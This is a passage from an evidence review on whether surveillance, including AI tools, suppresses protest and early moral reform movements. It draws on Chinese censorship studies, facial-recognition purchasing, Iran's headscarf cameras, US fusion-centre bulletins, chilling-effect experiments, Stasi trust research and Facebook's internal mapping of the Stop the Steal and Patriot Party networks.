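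A topic's political sensitivity made little difference to how often censors deleted posts about it. They deleted 24 per cent of posts on the topics the researchers had rated most sensitive, such as the artist Ai Weiwei, and 16 or 17 per cent of posts on the others, which included a popular video game.

Censorship depended much more on whether an event might bring people together than on whether posts criticised officials. King and colleagues found 87 sudden bursts of discussion, traced each to the event that set it off, and compared the share of posts deleted during the burst with the share deleted on the same topic at other times. The share rose by 27 percentage points on average when the event was a protest or involved someone who had organised protests before. It fell by 1 point when the event was a government policy and by 4 points when it was other news. Censors left many harsh attacks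 on officials online, but during a protest they deleted posts both supporting and opposing it.

Some of the deleted posts weren't political. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a false rumour that iodised salt protected against radiation caused a rush to buy salt in Zhejiang province, and censors heavily censored posts about it. They also removed every post supporting Chen Fei, an environmental campaigner whom the central government backed, from a local site. King and colleagues think this was probably because Chen had built a group with more than 400 members. Censors like these could see a moral reform movement as dangerous even if it criticised nobody, because it persuades strangers to act together.

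The same researchers later ran an experiment to test whether something else explained the pattern. PDEL's *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China* describes the design. Assistants opened 200 accounts on 100 sites and wrote 1,200 posts, with the kind of post randomly assigned to each account. The researchers also built their own social media site and hired Chinese firms to install the censorship software that existing sites used. *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2014) supported the earlier finding that sites publish criticism of the state but censor posts about events that could lead to collective action.

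Neither study measures what people were too afraid to write, or what happened to those the police arrested. Both also date from a period of looser controls on speech. In September 2013 China's highest court ruled that people could go to prison for a false and defamatory post if 500 others shared it, and the authorities have since tolerated much less criticism from people with large followings.

Police have treated at least one small group of moral reformers as these findings would suggest. In March 2015, just before International Women's Day, they detained five feminists who planned to hand out stickers against sexual harassment on public transport, and held them for 37 days. The women had been campaigning in public for years, so the police didn't need AI to find them.

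### What the police bought and whom they arrested

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether AI directly affected protest. They compiled news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. Among nearly three million government contracts, they found about 28,000 in which public security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. One contract, from Heilongjiang province in 2018, specified a system covering at least 30 million people.

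Local police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because police buy most where they expect trouble. To address this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people protest but which neither the police nor the protesters choose. Weather that favoured protest increased unrest less in places where the police had already bought more facial recognition. The increase was about a quarter smaller for each extra standard deviation of past purchases. Purchases by schools, hospitals and other bodies outside public security made no detectable difference, which suggests that the reduction came from policing and not from richer or better-run local government.

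The estimated reduction of a quarter applies only to weather-driven unrest, not to unrest overall. It is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval running from a cut of about 2 per cent to one of about 54 per cent. Beraja and colleagues say they aren't claiming that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

They also found that a year after buying the technology, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new ones had desk jobs. This modestly supports Amodei's worry that AI will reduce a state's need for people who might refuse an order. Companies that won police contracts after unrest also became about three times as likely to start exporting, so what one government pays for can become available to others.

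Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that better surveillance lets rulers arrest the few committed opponents and spend less on everyone else. Rulers who can't tell those opponents from mild grumblers have to keep everybody fairly content, for example with welfare.

To test this, Xu used the uneven spread of the Golden Shield, a national police surveillance system. Its first phase built population databases and put identity checks in hotels, stations and internet cafés. After 2005, counties where the police had finished this phase early spent between 3.6 and 11.6 per cent more on public security than other counties. The second phase put cameras on streets in 660 pilot counties, and Xu compared these counties with the rest using a list of 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017.

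Camera counties each detained about 0.1 more people a year than other counties, compared with an average of 0.13 across all counties. Xu describes this as almost a doubling. It amounts to one extra known prisoner per county every ten years, or about 60 a year across the pilot counties, though the list certainly misses many cases. So few arrests could still have had a large effect if the police picked out the one or two people a protest needed in order to spread, as in Granovetter's threshold model. Xu's data don't show whether the police did this.

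By 2017 the gap between the two groups of counties had closed. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most of the dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide. These explanations have opposite implications for a reform movement, and the data can't distinguish between them.

The clearest known case of a computer system being used to select people for detention comes from Xinjiang, the region in north-west China where most Uyghurs live. According to a government bulletin leaked in 2019, a police platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious during one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps, which the government called education and training, and detained another 706 as criminal suspects. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the app that officers used with the platform and found that many of its rules were simple, such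 as flagging homes that used an unusual amount of electricity. The system needed a lot of data but not very advanced AI. A government willing to lock up about two-thirds of the people on a list also has little reason to worry about the calibration dilemma.

### Language models in censorship and policing

Chinese censorship needed a lot of labour in 2011. King and colleagues reported that individual websites employed up to 1,000 censors each, and they thought no known software came close to the censors' accuracy. Language models could reduce that labour, but the evidence on how Chinese authorities use them comes mostly from leaks and from companies that caught their own customers using them this way.

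In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch described a leaked dataset of 133,000 texts that a language model was meant to sort by political sensitivity. The model's instructions gave top priority to subjects such as pollution, food safety, financial fraud and labour disputes, all of which have led to protests in China. The stated purpose was "public opinion work", a term Chinese officials use for censorship and propaganda. Nobody has publicly established who built the system or whether censors ever relied on it.

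OpenAI has published several cases involving ChatGPT. In February 2025 it banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to help with the code and sales material for a monitoring tool that would supposedly scan Western social media for calls to protest against China and pass them to the Chinese authorities. In October 2025 it described a user, apparently linked to the Chinese government, who wanted help with a proposal to compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records. In February 2026 it reported that someone linked to Chinese law enforcement had used ChatGPT to edit progress reports on a campaign to harass critics abroad, which still employed hundreds of people.

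These cases are good evidence of intent but weaker evidence of what works, because two of them are pitches for systems that may never have run, and people selling surveillance tend to exaggerate. They also come only from users careless enough to plan such work on an American company's servers. Chinese agencies can run Chinese models on their own computers, where no foreign company would see the work.

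### Health codes and blank paper

Chen and Zhan (2025) write that digital control in China "reached new heights" during the pandemic. The best-known abuse involved a health app that gave everyone a green, yellow or red code. A red code kept people off public transport and out of most buildings, and could send them into quarantine.

In April 2022, several small rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' savings. That June, depositors who travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money found that their Covid health codes had turned red, although they had not been ill or visited an outbreak area. The codes of companions who had no money in the banks stayed green. After a national outcry, the city admitted that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, and it punished five officials.

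This was precisely targeted early suppression, since the authorities knew who had a grievance and stopped them before they could gather. They did it without AI, using only a list of bank customers and the power to change a database. The suppression failed fairly quickly. On 10 July about a thousand depositors protested in Zhengzhou, where men in plain clothes beat many of them, and the next day the authorities promised to start repaying the smallest accounts.

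The White Paper protests came four months later. On 24 November 2022 a fire in a block of flats in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people, and many Chinese blamed Covid barriers for trapping the victims. Within three days, crowds in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities and students on dozens of campuses were holding up blank sheets of paper. Some in Shanghai called for Xi Jinping to resign.

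By the time of the protests against Covid rules, China had spent more than a decade building perhaps the world's most extensive surveillance system, but it didn't prevent them. The system was much better at finding people afterwards. Protesters told journalists that police had phoned or visited them within days, apparently because their phones had been near the gatherings. Officers also checked phones in the street for foreign apps. In Beijing, the police later held several young women for months, and friends said that interrogators had asked some of them about feminism and their reading groups. If so, the police used the protests to learn about a small moral reform movement that they might otherwise have left alone.

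### Iran's cameras and Iran's guns

Iran's use of cameras is more directly relevant to moral change, because the state uses them to enforce a moral rule that many citizens reject. The law requires women to cover their hair in public. In September 2022, 22-year-old Mahsa Amini died in custody after the morality police arrested her over her clothing. Months of protest followed, and security forces killed hundreds of people.

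In April 2023, Iran's police announced that they would use cameras to identify women without headscarves. By mid-June they had sent almost a million warning texts about unveiled women in cars and ordered the owners of more than 133,000 vehicles to keep them off the road temporarily. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in March 2025 that the authorities also used drones, facial recognition at the gate of a Tehran university, and an app through which approved members of the public could report unveiled women. Enforcement combined some AI with many human informers.

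Many women continued to leave their hair uncovered, and by 2025 this was common in Tehran. In December 2024 the government postponed enforcing a harsher headscarf law that parliament had passed. Iran is a fairly good counterexample to the idea that automated enforcement freezes moral change, but the movement was no longer small when the cameras arrived. Women who uncovered their hair in 2023 had already seen thousands of others do it. If the cameras had been running in 2012, the first women to do so might have been much more isolated.

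In January 2026 the government used a cruder form of control. Protests over the collapse of the currency had begun in late December 2025 and grown into nationwide anti-government demonstrations. The authorities cut off the internet on 8 January, and security forces killed thousands of people over the next few days. The government admitted to about 3,000 deaths, and human rights groups counted far more.

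Iran's cameras and informers hadn't kept the protests small, and the state lost much of what it could have learned from people's messages when it shut down the internet. Officers may have used cameras to trace protesters afterwards, but the killings mainly required armed men willing to shoot. Their willingness ended the demonstrations. East Germany's leaders couldn't count on their own forces to shoot in Leipzig.

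### India's student protests

The Indian protests of 2026 began with a satirical political party. In May, India's chief justice compared unemployed young people to cockroaches, and some of them responded with the Cockroach Janta Party, named after the governing Bharatiya Janata Party. At about the same time, the authorities cancelled the results of the national medical entrance exam, which 2.2 million students had taken, because someone had probably leaked the paper. By June, tens of thousands of students were protesting in Delhi to demand the education minister's resignation.

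*In Modi's India, somebody is always watching* (Inzamam and Kar, 2026), reported from the protests in June and July, describes AI-enabled cameras along the surrounding streets, a permanent surveillance tower, drones, and photographers working for the police. A van with eight cameras stood outside the entrance and used facial recognition to compare faces with police databases in real time.

William Tharien, a 19-year-old student, said he always felt watched and had seen police detain students at a metro station. He said officers were recognising people from footage, partly by their bags and masks. His account doesn't establish whether software made those matches or officers did it by eye.

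The police also used tear gas, pellet guns and bamboo sticks. The equipment that Inzamam and Kar describe was watching a crowd that had already gathered, so this was not early detection. The Cockroach Janta Party went from an online joke to a mass protest within weeks. The country's government had reason to be nervous, because youth protests had recently toppled governments in Nepal, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka.

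### Watching lawful movements in democracies

American police have paid attention to protest movements at a much earlier stage. In December 2025 the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, part of the Philadelphia Police Department, sent other police agencies a bulletin about opponents of AI data centres. The center is one of the country's fusion centres, which share intelligence among local, state and federal police. Its analysts wrote that violent extremists were probably interested in attacking data centres, and that three planned sites in the region could attract protests.

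Sledge and Biddle (2026) obtained the bulletin for *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*. Its writers admitted that they had no specific information about plans to attack data centres in the area. They relied on news reports and social media posts, including one by somebody who wanted to "burn down" data centres, references to a fictional anti-robot movement in *Dune*, and a Facebook meme.

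The Philadelphia analysts also listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk from violent extremists. The First Amendment to the US constitution protects free speech and peaceful assembly, so the analysts were treating some lawful protest as a warning sign. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that they expected opposition to take the form of vandalism, protests or "more disruptive First Amendment activity", a list that mixes lawful and criminal acts. Gizmodo also mentions reports by the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and other fusion centres on what they call "anti-tech extremists".

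The accounts of the Philadelphia bulletin show that police monitored opponents of AI, but not that they used AI to do it. An analyst using ordinary search tools could have gathered everything the accounts describe.

The same is true of the monitoring of DeFlock, a project that began in 2024 with a public map of cameras that read number plates. Flock Safety makes many of the cameras, and campaigners ask local politicians to cancel contracts with the company. DeFlock's founder, Will Freeman, says that more than 100 contracts have ended this way.

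404 Media's *The Government is Monitoring Anti-Flock TikTok and Instagram Accounts* describes fusion-centre bulletins from summer 2026 that warned police about DeFlock's national week of action in August. The event consisted of public meetings, marches and information sessions. Almost three weeks before it began, a bulletin from northern Florida listed the 11 cities in the state that had signed up.

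The police had a real crime to worry about, since people had damaged or removed a few dozen cameras and some were posting instructions online. Freeman says DeFlock has never called for vandalism and that some of the accounts the analysts cited used its name without permission. The bulletins told officers to step up patrols around the cameras. Nothing in 404 Media's account suggests that the police stopped the meetings, but they had found a small, lawful movement and mapped where it would meet. This is the sort of early detection the third premise describes, and it apparently took only ordinary monitoring.

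Courts can make such monitoring much more dangerous. Privacy International's *Prosecuted for Protesting* describes the trial of four Colombian activists after a national strike in 2021. Prosecutors relied heavily on intercepted communications. They also presented evidence that the four belonged to several open WhatsApp groups, without proving that the defendants had created them. The authorities checked whether the four had liked or shared Facebook posts that allegedly incited violence. An appeal court upheld their convictions, which included terrorism. This monitoring also involved no AI that Privacy International mentions. Facial recognition does use AI, and Privacy International's 2026 report, *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’*, includes Brazil, Israel and the United Kingdom among its examples of authoritarian use.

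In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, the journalist James Ball (2026) argues that AI has already removed the main practical limit on surveillance in democracies, which was the capacity to analyse the data. Ball notes that when Edward Snowden revealed the US National Security Agency's mass data collection in 2013, the agency was collecting far more than it could analyse and struggled to show Congress any successes. Its best example was a single donation of $8,500 to a Somali terrorist group. Ball thinks current language models could do the analysis, leaving policy and money as the remaining limits.

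Ball is probably right about what the models can do, since they can easily read and summarise huge numbers of messages. But that doesn't show that a government uses them this way, and Ball's example of a federal crackdown on protesters is hypothetical. The known American bulletins come from a police system that still seems to depend on people noticing posts.

### When governments use the information to give way

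A government that learns what people are angry about can also respond to their complaints. Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu tested this in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016) by sending requests for help to 2,103 Chinese county governments through their websites. About a third replied to an ordinary request. Although the Chinese state deletes public calls for protest, counties replied considerably more often when the writer privately threatened to organise a protest or complain to higher officials.

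Noema's *China's ‘responsive’ authoritarianism* calls China's system "consultative" and "responsive" compared with other authoritarian systems. It also cites research suggesting that local officials' microblogs may have improved public services but left the balance of power between officials and citizens largely unchanged.

Chinese authorities made concessions after protests in 2022. The Henan authorities began repaying bank depositors the week after they protested, and on 7 December, less than two weeks after the blank-paper protests began, the central government dropped most of its Covid restrictions. Protest wasn't the only reason for dropping them, since the Omicron variant was spreading too fast for lockdowns to contain and the restrictions were damaging the economy.

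Xu found that welfare spending grew more slowly where the Golden Shield arrived. It should have grown faster if surveillance mainly helped officials learn what people needed. Xu estimates that welfare spending ended up about 31 million yuan lower per county than it would otherwise have been, and security spending about 29 million yuan higher. Counties with the later camera systems also had 2.4 per cent fewer hospital beds than expected, although Xu found no clear effect on school enrolment or welfare centres.

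Part of that evidence is doubtful. Xu also counts lower output of grain, cotton and oil crops in camera counties as a sign that officials were investing less in farming. But those counties may have been turning farmland into towns faster, and police put cameras in towns. The welfare results cover only the first two years after the system's first phase, so they may be weak evidence of how officials used it later.

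Concessions like these may not help a moral reform movement much, because officials can repay a bank deposit without anybody changing their mind about right and wrong. China passed its first national law against domestic violence in December 2015, nine months after the police detained the five feminists. The government could accept part of what feminists wanted while preventing them from organising to ask for more. Reforms that officials already find acceptable can still happen this way, perhaps even sooner, but a movement has little chance to win over people who find its views shocking.

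### Which links have been measured

Premise 4 is really a chain of several claims, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

| Claim | Evidence | How strong it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Censors target organising more than criticism | King and colleagues, China, 2011 | Measured, but the censors were mostly human |
| Police buy AI surveillance after unrest | Beraja and colleagues, China, 2014–20 | Measured |
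| That AI then reduces unrest | The same study | Measured, but imprecisely and only for weather-driven unrest |
| Surveillance leads to more political arrests | Xu, China, 2006–17 | Measured, mostly before AI |
| Police in democracies watch small, lawful movements | Sledge and Biddle, 404 Media, 2025–26 | Documented, without AI |
| States use language models to find dissent | Leaks and company reports, 2025–26 | Plans documented, results mostly unknown |
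| AI has stopped a moral reform movement while it was small | None | Inferred |

There is much better evidence that governments want to stop movements early than that AI has let them do it. China, Iran and the United States all watched reformers or protesters with whatever tools they had, and several of the most precise operations, including the Henan health codes, used nothing more advanced than a database. AI would make such operations cheaper and let a government run many more at once, but nobody has yet measured that effect on a young movement.

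The best measurement, by Beraja and colleagues, shows that facial recognition reduced some protests, but their data can't separate protests that police broke up early from those that never started because people expected a camera to recognise them.

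## How being watched deters people who are never targeted

Surveillance can stop a movement that nobody has detected. If the people who might have started it think they may be watched, some will keep their doubts to themselves, and no group will form. Beraja and colleagues couldn't isolate this effect, so the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

### Fear of punishment and pressure to conform

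Penney (2025) argues in *Chilling Effects* that much of the chilling effect of laws and surveillance comes from pressure to conform. When people sense a threat and aren't sure how to stay safe, they copy what they take to be the norms of their group, often without noticing. Lawyers usually explain the effect as fear of punishment, in which people hear about a law or a surveillance programme, weigh the risk and decide to keep quiet.

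Penney told Hendrix (2026), in *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*, that four factors make a chilling effect worse: observation, uncertainty, personalisation (how directly the threat singles out a person or their group), and the power and authority of whoever is behind it. For example, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stop the Chill* (2026) notes that in 2025 the US State Department announced it would use AI to examine the social media accounts of people on student visas. Students who read this knew that a powerful department might be watching people like them, but not which posts would count against them, so the announcement could silence even students whose accounts were never examined.

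Schneier and Penney call these effects additive, meaning that a system that combines more of the factors deters people more. This is plausible, but Penney drew the list from a review of many separate studies, and none of the experiments described below varies all four factors.

If people stay quiet because they fear punishment, they still know what they think, and a believable promise not to punish them should lead them to speak up again. If they are conforming, such a promise would help less, and some may never notice that they had a doubt.

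Penney says people under threat conform to the norms of the group they identify with, which isn't always the majority, so members of a hateful online community may become more hateful. Members of an established reform movement might likewise become more committed to it. But someone who has only begun to doubt an old rule may not have found a group that shares those doubts.

### Reading less about terrorism

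The chilling effect of surveillance is hard to measure because nobody can observe what people would have said without it. American courts have also been sceptical of claims that it causes harm. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA), partly because it did not count the challengers' fear of being watched as an injury.

Four months later, Edward Snowden's disclosures about the NSA gave researchers a natural experiment. Penney (2016), in an earlier article also called *Chilling Effects*, counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects linked to terrorism, such as dirty bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. Apart from the article on Hamas, whose traffic soared during two wars in Gaza, views of these articles fell immediately by about 24 per cent. Traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about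 15 per cent at the same time, so the disclosures might explain the remaining 9 points or so. Views of the terrorism articles had been rising by about 41,000 a month before June 2013, and afterwards they fell by about 26,000 a month. Views of articles on security agencies and infrastructure showed no clear change.

The study had no true control group, since the disclosures could affect everyone. Readers may also have found the same information elsewhere. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had probably raised interest in terrorism, and that interest would have faded by the summer anyway. Penney cites another study, based partly on searches with Microsoft's Bing, in which people were more careful about their privacy just after the disclosures but soon stopped.

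Reading about dirty bombs is also very different from questioning a moral rule. Penney told Hendrix about a more relevant study, carried out with the legal scholar Danielle Citron after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022. It found a chilling effect on Google searches and Wikipedia traffic. But some of those readers may have had good reason to fear prosecution, so the result doesn't show that people hold back when they face no legal danger.

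### Experiments with reminders

The communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff tested the effect on dissent more directly in *Under Surveillance* (2016). She reminded some of her 255 participants, chosen at random, that the government monitors the internet. She then showed all of them an invented Facebook post about US air strikes on Islamic State in Iraq, and asked what they thought most Americans believed about the strikes and whether they would give their own opinion.

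People who approved of surveillance and thought the government was watching spoke up more when they believed they were in the majority and less when they believed they weren't. Elektor Magazine's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds* reports that people who tolerated surveillance showed the same pattern more weakly, and that these two groups made up most of the sample.

A moral reform movement starts in the minority, so this result suggests that surveillance would discourage its supporters from speaking and encourage its opponents. But the sample was small, and Stoycheff measured what people said they would do about a single post.

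Two larger experiments came out in 2026. For *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), Festic, Büchi and colleagues sent 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland 19 prompts over six weeks. Each time, participants read a randomly chosen amount about the automatic collection and analysis of people's online data. When they read more about it than usual, they felt less comfortable than usual searching for information, sharing opinions and disclosing things about themselves.

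People who read more of this material over the whole six weeks weren't reliably less comfortable than people who read less, so the chilling effect may fade soon after each reminder. But the material was assigned at random, so most people probably saw similar amounts in total, which makes this a weak test of whether the effect builds up.

The other experiment took place in Kazakhstan, where police and soldiers had killed hundreds of people during protests in January 2022. Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, surveyed 5,025 people. Some, chosen at random, read a reminder that the government could see what they did online, and others read a promise that encryption would protect their answers. The reminder lowered the response rate on sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points. The promise made no detectable difference, either because people didn't believe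 it or because fear of punishment wasn't the main reason for their silence.

Researchers can randomise reminders of surveillance, but not surveillance itself. Everyone in Karpa's survey already lived under surveillance, and any silence it had already caused was the same in every group. Comparing the groups could not reveal that silence, so the 3.3 points measure only the effect of one more reminder.

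Neither experiment tests AI specifically, but a Dutch project described in Big Data & Society (2025) did look at it. Its researchers observed Extinction Rebellion climate protests in The Hague and interviewed activists, police officers and others. They confirmed a link between technology and a chilling effect on protest, but interviews like these can't show how many people stayed at home.

### What informers did to trust

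The best evidence on long-term effects comes from East Germany. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2020) compares places with many Stasi informers per head to places with fewer. The Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already discontented, which could bias a simple comparison. But the Stasi's regional offices also differed in how heavily they recruited, so neighbouring counties on either side of a regional border could be much alike except in their number of informers.

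After reunification, people in places that had had more informers trusted one another and public institutions less. They also earned less, were more likely to be unemployed and were less likely to be self-employed. The loss of trust matters most for a young movement, whose members have to confide in one another before they can do anything in public.

The Stasi watched every county, so the study compares heavy surveillance with somewhat lighter surveillance and probably understates the total effect. It also can't fully separate the deterrent effect of being watched from the harm the Stasi did to the people it targeted.

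Findings about the Stasi may not carry over to AI. Its informers were often colleagues and friends, so people who learned about them had good reason to distrust those around them. Software that reads messages gives people less reason to distrust each other. Rodas (2026) argues in *The Algorithmic Commissar* that AI monitoring on Chinese campuses does destroy trust between students before any movement can form. But the article has no new data, and much of the fear it describes is of classmates who might inform.

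### Why the first few people may hold back most

At the private, experimental stage that Schneier describes, people have no crowd to hide in and are often doing something illegal or shameful, so the threat feels personal. By Penney's account, that should make the chilling effect stronger.

Karpa's results fit this. The surveillance reminder cut answers by 6.1 points among people who regularly used foreign media and by 0.9 points among everyone else. Karpa's explanation is that better-informed people know which subjects are dangerous. The regular users of foreign media were also more willing than others to give political opinions in general, and they are the people most likely to bring in a new moral idea from abroad.

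A small deterrent effect can add up if an idea has to pass through several private steps. Suppose someone has to read about the idea, tell a friend, find others who agree and arrange to meet them, and each step has a 50 per cent chance of happening. The idea gets through all four about 6.3 per cent of the time. If surveillance lowers the chance of each step by 6 percentage points, roughly the effect Karpa's reminder had on the answers of foreign-media users, that falls to about 3.7 per cent. There would be 40 per cent fewer new movements, and the average wait for one that succeeds would be two-thirds longer.

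That would be a serious delay but not a freeze. To prevent 99 per cent of new movements, surveillance would have to cut the chance of each step from 50 per cent to about 16 per cent. None of these experiments found an effect nearly that large, but none could measure the full effect of living under surveillance.

The people who start movements may also be unusually hard to frighten. In Stoycheff's experiment, people who opposed surveillance didn't follow the pattern of speaking up only when in the majority. Festic and colleagues cite a survey in Hong Kong, where opponents of the government were more afraid of the new national security law. They guarded their privacy more as a result, and also participated more in politics. But these people already knew they disagreed with the authorities, and someone with only a vague doubt has less reason to take a risk.

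### Whether fearful silence is brittle

Citizens who believe that AI sees everything censor themselves, which gives rulers far more obedience than their systems could enforce. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the panopticon bluff, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates never know whether the guard is watching them. They think rulers who rely on the fear of being watched are creating future problems for themselves.

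The bluff also misleads the rulers, because preference falsification hides discontent from them. Once people see the system fail, fear can quickly turn to anger. Their examples are Henan's red health codes and Tehran's cameras. East Germany in 1989 also supports their case, since the Stasi, despite its huge staff, could not keep people afraid once the crowds grew.

A mathematical model by Jann and Schottmüller (2015) suggests that the bluff may hold up better than this. In the model, a warden decides how much to spend on guards, and prisoners can escape only if they act together. Limiting what prisoners know, as the panopticon does, often works best for the warden, especially when there are many prisoners. Each prisoner may suspect that there are few guards but can't be sure that the others will try to escape.

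If people behave like this, learning privately that a surveillance system works poorly won't be enough to make them speak. They also need to know that others know this too. Women in Tehran could see one another's uncovered hair, but someone quietly rethinking a moral rule can't see who else is doing the same.

A bluff also collapses only if people are hiding their discontent, and a new moral view usually has few secret supporters. Most Americans who condemned homosexuality in 1950 probably meant it. If surveillance had kept the first few dissenters quiet, its public failure would not have revealed a hidden majority.

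Some of the harm from surveillance also lasts after people stop being afraid. East Germans stopped fearing the Stasi within months, but the lower trust that Lichter and colleagues measured persisted after it was gone.

### How to tell silence from agreement

If a norm doesn't change in a closely watched society, people may be keeping quiet or they may like the norm. Researchers can find out with a list experiment, in which they ask people how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. A random half of the people get a list with one extra, sensitive statement. The difference between the two groups' average answers estimates the share of people who agree with that statement, and hardly anyone has to reveal their own view. If private support for a reform grew for years while almost nobody defended it in public, silence would be a likely reason for the lack of change.

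A study limited to people who already hold a new view would miss those who never formed it because they never read or heard about it. To include them, researchers would need to compare similar places where heavy surveillance arrived at different times, for reasons unrelated to local opinion, and track an attitude such as acceptance of divorce for decades. If attitudes changed more slowly in the places with more surveillance, even where police arrested hardly anyone, the deterrent effect of being watched would be a plausible cause.

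Researchers would also have to separate fear of the state from fear of the neighbours, which Mill thought did more to keep people quiet. A case where surveillance stopped but the neighbours stayed the same would help. The closest is the Guatemalan earthquake, when dissidents organised once the state could no longer watch them. But they were opposing a violent government, not trying to change their neighbours' moral views.

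None of these studies follows a moral norm for long enough to show that people's silence kept it in place. Such a study might take a generation, and a government whose surveillance was deterring dissent would have little reason to allow it.

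## How platforms have suppressed movements and minority speech

An online platform can slow a movement without frightening anyone, because the company decides how many people see each post. It can demote a post or group, which means quietly showing it to fewer people without removing it.

The fourth premise, about how early detection would be used, therefore has to cover companies as well as governments. The best-documented corporate case is Facebook's action in early 2021 against the Patriot Party, a would-be American political party on the far right with links to armed groups. Few people would call its aims moral reform, but Facebook's method could work against many other kinds of movement.

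### What Facebook missed in 2020

On the night of the 2020 US presidential election, supporters of Donald Trump created a Facebook group called Stop the Steal, based on the false claim that his opponents had stolen the election. Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook* (2021) reports that the group had more than 360,000 members when Facebook removed it two days later. Members moved to other groups, and for a while almost all the fastest-growing groups on the site belonged to the movement. The founders also used the ban as publicity, telling rallies around the country that Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had shut the group down, according to BuzzFeed News' *Hindsight Is 20/20*.

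On 6 January 2021, Trump supporters stormed the US Capitol. That March, a Facebook task force wrote an internal report on what the company had missed, and BuzzFeed News later published the text. Facebook had judged each group and page separately, and most individual posts broke no rule, so staff didn't recognise that the groups and pages formed one movement until after the riot.

According to the report, the Stop the Steal groups grew quickly even though Facebook had limited each person to 100 invitations a day. About 67 per cent of new members joined because somebody invited them. Most inviters brought in fewer than ten people, but 0.3 per cent of inviters sent 30 per cent of the invitations. The largest group had 137 of these "super-inviters", who had each invited more than 500 people, and 88 of them also ran other Stop the Steal groups.

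These figures suggest that a company could stop a movement by blocking invitations from 0.3 per cent of the inviters. This would remove nearly a third of all invitations, and almost none of the movement's supporters would notice any restriction on their own accounts.

### How staff mapped the movement

The task force looked for what it called an "information corridor", the part of the social network where a movement's message circulates. Staff built one for Stop the Steal in four steps.

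1. They found the people who posted most often in language that denied the election result and who used a wide variety of such terms. There were 6,450 of these "high engagers".
2. They fanned out to everyone the high engagers interacted with.
3. From those people, they kept the ones who also used a lot of this language, and the ones whom classifiers (software trained to sort posts or people into categories) rated as likely to use it. Together with the high engagers, these people made up the corridor.
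4. Inside the corridor, they looked for amplifiers, who had ties to many other members, and for a tightly knit core.

They found the core using k-core decomposition. An analyst picks a number *k*, removes everyone with fewer than *k* ties, and repeats this until everyone left has at least *k* ties to others who are left. If *k* is 3, four friends who all talk to one another stay in, but someone with 50 contacts who talk to nobody else drops out, because the contacts are removed first.

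The third step matters most for early detection because it let staff include people who had said little or nothing about the election, so Facebook could act on a prediction about them. *Facebook increasingly suppresses political movements it deems dangerous*, a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Fox Business, quotes an internal document that describes using AI to find the users "most at risk of being pulled into the problematic community".

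The task force found that 4,025 of the high engagers, which it put at 63 per cent, had messaged one another or interacted with one another's posts. The figure for the whole corridor was 77 per cent. The task force took this as a sign that most of the amplification came from a cohesive movement. But staff had chosen many corridor members because they interacted with high engagers, so the method produced some of that cohesion. People who post constantly about one subject also tend to meet in the same groups. Without the same figures for other groups, such as gun owners or vegans, 63 per cent is hard to interpret.

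The content of the posts was better evidence of harm. Corridor members posted 31 per cent more violence and incitement, and 33 per cent more hate speech, than the wider community around the high engagers. Nearly 43 per cent of Stop the Steal groups had at least five pieces of content that Facebook classed as violence and incitement, compared with 0.89 per cent of all groups about politics and social issues.

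The task force needed this second kind of evidence because respectable movements can also show its signs of coordination, which included rapid growth, shared organisers, a common logo and private groups for administrators. The American Anti-Slavery Society of the 1830s would have shown several of them. The report concedes that a democratic or human rights movement may legitimately use the same techniques to grow.

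### The Patriot Party

After the riot, some Trump supporters who thought that Stop the Steal had failed began promoting a new party, the Patriot Party. *Broken Promises*, a February 2021 report by the Tech Transparency Project, which monitors technology companies, counted 51 Patriot Party groups with 90,420 members on 20 January. One group gained 105,000 members in eight days before Facebook removed it.

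Founding a political party broke none of Facebook's rules. But staff who were already mapping Stop the Steal saw the name "Patriot Party" spreading through the same network, and they acted much sooner than they had in November. They made the party's content harder to share and its groups less visible, and temporarily limited what super-inviters and the most prolific posters could do. When Facebook disabled a group and its members rushed to join another, staff restricted that one too. According to one internal memo, they had managed to "nip terms like Patriot Party in the bud before mass adoption".

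Facebook had some good reasons to worry. The Tech Transparency Project found members recruiting for local militias, and groups that had arranged transport and hotel rooms for rallies in Washington, including the one that led to the riot. On the evening of 6 January, someone posted in one group that it was time for good men to do "Very Bad Things", and replies included "let the civil war begin". Yet Facebook's task force wrote that neither Stop the Steal nor the Patriot Party was directly mobilising violence offline. This is hard to reconcile with the hotel bookings, and suggests the task force had a different kind of harm in mind.

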